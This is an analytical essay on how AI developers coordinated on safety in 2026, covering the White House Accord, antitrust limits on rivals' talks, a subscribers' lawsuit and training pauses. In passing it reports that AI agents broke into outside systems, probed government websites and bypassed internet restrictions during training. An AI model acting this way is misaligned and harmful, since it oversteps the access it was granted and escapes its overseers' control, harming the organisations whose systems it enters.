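On 29 September six companies signed a different agreement with President Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

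Meta and Nvidia signed weeks after their chief executives had rejected much of what Amodei proposed. They may not have changed their minds. The reported terms commit each company to controlling its own models, which is close to what Zuckerberg already favoured, and put no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. The Accord brought in more companies than the pacing proposal did, probably because it committed them to less.

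On 3 December, officials and the six companies met to set dates. CNA quotes the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls over how models behave in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
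| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The Accord's deadlines make it easier to check than most AI pledges. By February, anyone should be able to ask whether a company has named an auditor and whether its board committee has met. Compliance could still mean little, because a company could set its internal standards low and auditors might check only procedures, as they did in the chemical industry. The White House also named no penalty for missing a deadline, and companies promised only to aim for a board committee meeting.

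The controls are meant to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which closely describes what OpenAI's agents did in July. The wording suggests that the summer's incidents shaped what the companies and officials agreed to, though they may also have had other reasons for holding talks.

Many of the same companies joined other declarations that autumn. In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed a "Paris call" for AI safety. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when necessary to stop harm from spreading. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google and Meta had not signed when Canada announced its support. The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, though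 The National notes that they were not intended to shape future regulation.

### What antitrust law allows rivals to discuss

Under American antitrust law, a company may slow down on its own, but the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, without hearing any justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

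Whether safety talks break antitrust law depends on what the rivals discuss. They take little risk when they tell each other about a security flaw or compare testing methods. The risk grows if they exchange release dates, training plans or details of what an unreleased model can do, because each could use that information to decide how hard to compete. An agreement on when to release models, or on how fast to improve them, would carry the most risk.

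In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats, if the sharing was properly designed. They reasoned that such information differs from information about prices and business plans. That reasoning applies well to a warning about a new jailbreak but poorly to a warning about an unreleased model, whose capabilities are also commercially sensitive information.

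The 2014 statement also concerns what companies tell one another and doesn't permit them to agree on what to do next. Two developers could probably warn each other about the same flaw, but each would have to decide separately whether to delay its model.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which had described some arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. The withdrawal helps explain why Meserole was still asking Congress for clearer rules in 2026.

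Competitors can violate antitrust law even when they sincerely act for the sake of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the law presumes competition to be good, and that only Congress could decide otherwise. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better case for a common safety test, since it could help customers compare models and so strengthen competition.

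Officials' encouragement of the talks is also a weak legal defense. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies, which said the government had known about and supported their efforts to hold up prices. Even if the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus, its advice did not exempt them from the law.

Antitrust enforcers have also challenged cooperation that companies described as serving the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. The government thought competition would have produced cleaner cars sooner. Critics could make the same argument against AI companies that shared safety research and agreed that none would get ahead of the others in using it.

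### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI, and called SpaceX by the White House) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs think most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when the other leaders publicly answered Amodei, but say it began with the employees' statement in July.

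The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This is sensible because American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for measures that would limit competition. The employees' statement was partly such a request, so it may be weak evidence of a conspiracy.

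The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed, not just that they acted alike. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a case cannot proceed if the complaint offers only similar conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. "Dario is right" is an opinion and commits xAI to nothing. Altman's promise to match Anthropic looks more like an agreement, but he promised to admit evaluators, not to hold back a product. The private talks that The Information reported may interest the plaintiffs more than the public posts if those talks covered the speed of development as well as standards.

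Subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. If a company slowed down because its own agents had escaped, its customers would have received the same product without any agreement. But even a weak case could affect the companies' behaviour. People who win private antitrust suits can recover three times their losses, and these services have many subscribers. A court normally takes months to decide whether a case like this can go ahead, and meanwhile a company's lawyers have reason to keep its executives out of conversations about pace.

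Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the government mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption. The two may have had different activities in mind, since OpenAI can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, while an agreement on pacing carries a serious legal risk.

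A waiver from the administration would not have removed the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying it does not intend to sue them over a proposed arrangement, but customers and state governments can still sue. Only Congress can grant a full exemption. Trump showed little interest in helping and called warnings that AI could take over the world a "hoax", though he was not talking about antitrust.

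A law Congress passed in 2004 lets a standards body that notifies the government limit its antitrust damages to actual losses. The body's procedures must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, and the limit does not cover the companies that take part. Three rivals writing standards by themselves would struggle to meet these conditions. If the planned authority admitted critics, customers and smaller developers, it would be legally safer and less exposed to Gomez's complaint, but its discussions would be less private.

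### The training pauses

The pauses in training are the clearest changes in conduct. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

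Both companies acted before Amodei published his essay, and both had recently discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Private talks about standards may already have begun, but both companies had enough reason to stop without them. A developer that has lost control of its agents risks lawsuits, new regulation and further break-ins if it carries on, whatever its rivals do.

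OpenAI paused again in late September. By 25 September it had said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as access to other software. Press Trust of India (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

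The new incident is the simplest explanation for this pause, although the pause did follow the talks and came two days after Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. The September exchanges might have made the decision easier, since a company that expects its rivals to be careful has less to fear from stopping. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI would have kept training if Altman had never replied to Amodei. The pauses also differed in date, length and scope, as one would expect if each company was dealing with its own problems.

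Anthropic's later conduct qualifies the argument it made in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. Six months later, it stopped some of its training for several weeks to repair security, though no rival had agreed to do the same. It could evidently sustain that pause, but an open-ended one, which the old promise could have required, would have been far harder to sustain.

### Four explanations

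The companies may have moved because rivals persuaded them, the break-ins alarmed them, they feared regulation or liability, or they wanted to protect their market position. These explanations differ most in what they predict about companies outside the group of three.

| Explanation | Meta | Nvidia | xAI | Mistral and Cohere, which publish some of their models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | Stays opposed unless it joins the talks | Stays opposed unless it joins the talks | Gives consistent reasons for pacing and acts on them | Stay opposed unless they join the talks |
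| Response to a shock | Becomes more cautious, as it builds similar systems | Changes less, as it mainly sells chips | Becomes more cautious | Become more cautious |
| Fear of regulation or liability | Accepts mild rules that might forestall stricter ones | Accepts mild rules | Accepts mild rules | Accept mild rules, but resist any that open models cannot meet |
| Protection of market position | Opposes rules written by the leaders | Opposes a slowdown that would reduce demand for chips | Unclear, as it might catch up or lose its chance to | Oppose rules written by the leaders |
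| What happened | Rejected coordination, signed the Accord, had not signed the Paris call | Dismissed the warnings, signed the Accord | Musk endorsed the essay; xAI signed the Accord | Cohere attacked the leaders' plans; both signed the Paris call |

Market position predicts the opposition well. Nvidia sells chips, and a slower industry would need fewer of them. Meta and Cohere had no part in writing the leaders' plans. Market position is less useful for explaining xAI's stance, because it could have accounted for either support or opposition from Musk. Cohere's signature on the Paris call also suggests that Gomez meant what he said about accepting guardrails. If he had only wanted to avoid restrictions, he would have had little reason to promise independent testing and emergency shutdowns alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

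Fear of regulation could explain the Accord, since companies with very different views of the danger all signed it. It explains the calls for federal law less well. Amodei wanted an agency that could block his own company's products, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also asked for a government regulator. These companies may have been more worried about having to satisfy many different laws. All three July plans favored American leadership over a patchwork of state rules, and Australia's promise of binding standards in November showed that companies could indeed face differing laws. As for liability, the lawsuit of 18 September came too late to have caused what happened on 12 September, and it gave companies a reason to talk less.

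The shock best explains the timing and scope of the pauses and the Accord's wording about unexpected access. It also helps explain why the subject became urgent for staff. In September, two researchers who had left leading developers publicly warned that AI could kill people on a vast scale, which put pressure on managers who compete to hire such people. But Huang saw the same break-in and continued to dismiss the warnings. Companies interpreted the break-in according to what they already believed and what they sold.

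Persuasion is the explanation with the least support. Amodei had been calling for a coordinated pause since before the break-in, and neither Hassabis nor Musk needed convincing in September. Judging by their public statements, the men who agreed with Amodei already held similar views, and none of those who disagreed changed their minds. The private talks may have persuaded specialists on narrower questions, such as how to define an incident or qualify an auditor, but the companies have published no record of those talks.

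The talks could more plausibly have changed what each company expected of the others. If Altman learned in private that Anthropic was serious about admitting evaluators, he could match the offer with less fear of being the only one to do so, without changing his beliefs about risk. Emails and notes from before 12 September could show whether this happened. If the court in the subscribers' case orders the companies to hand over documents, the plaintiffs may obtain the first detailed record of what rival AI developers say to each other in private.
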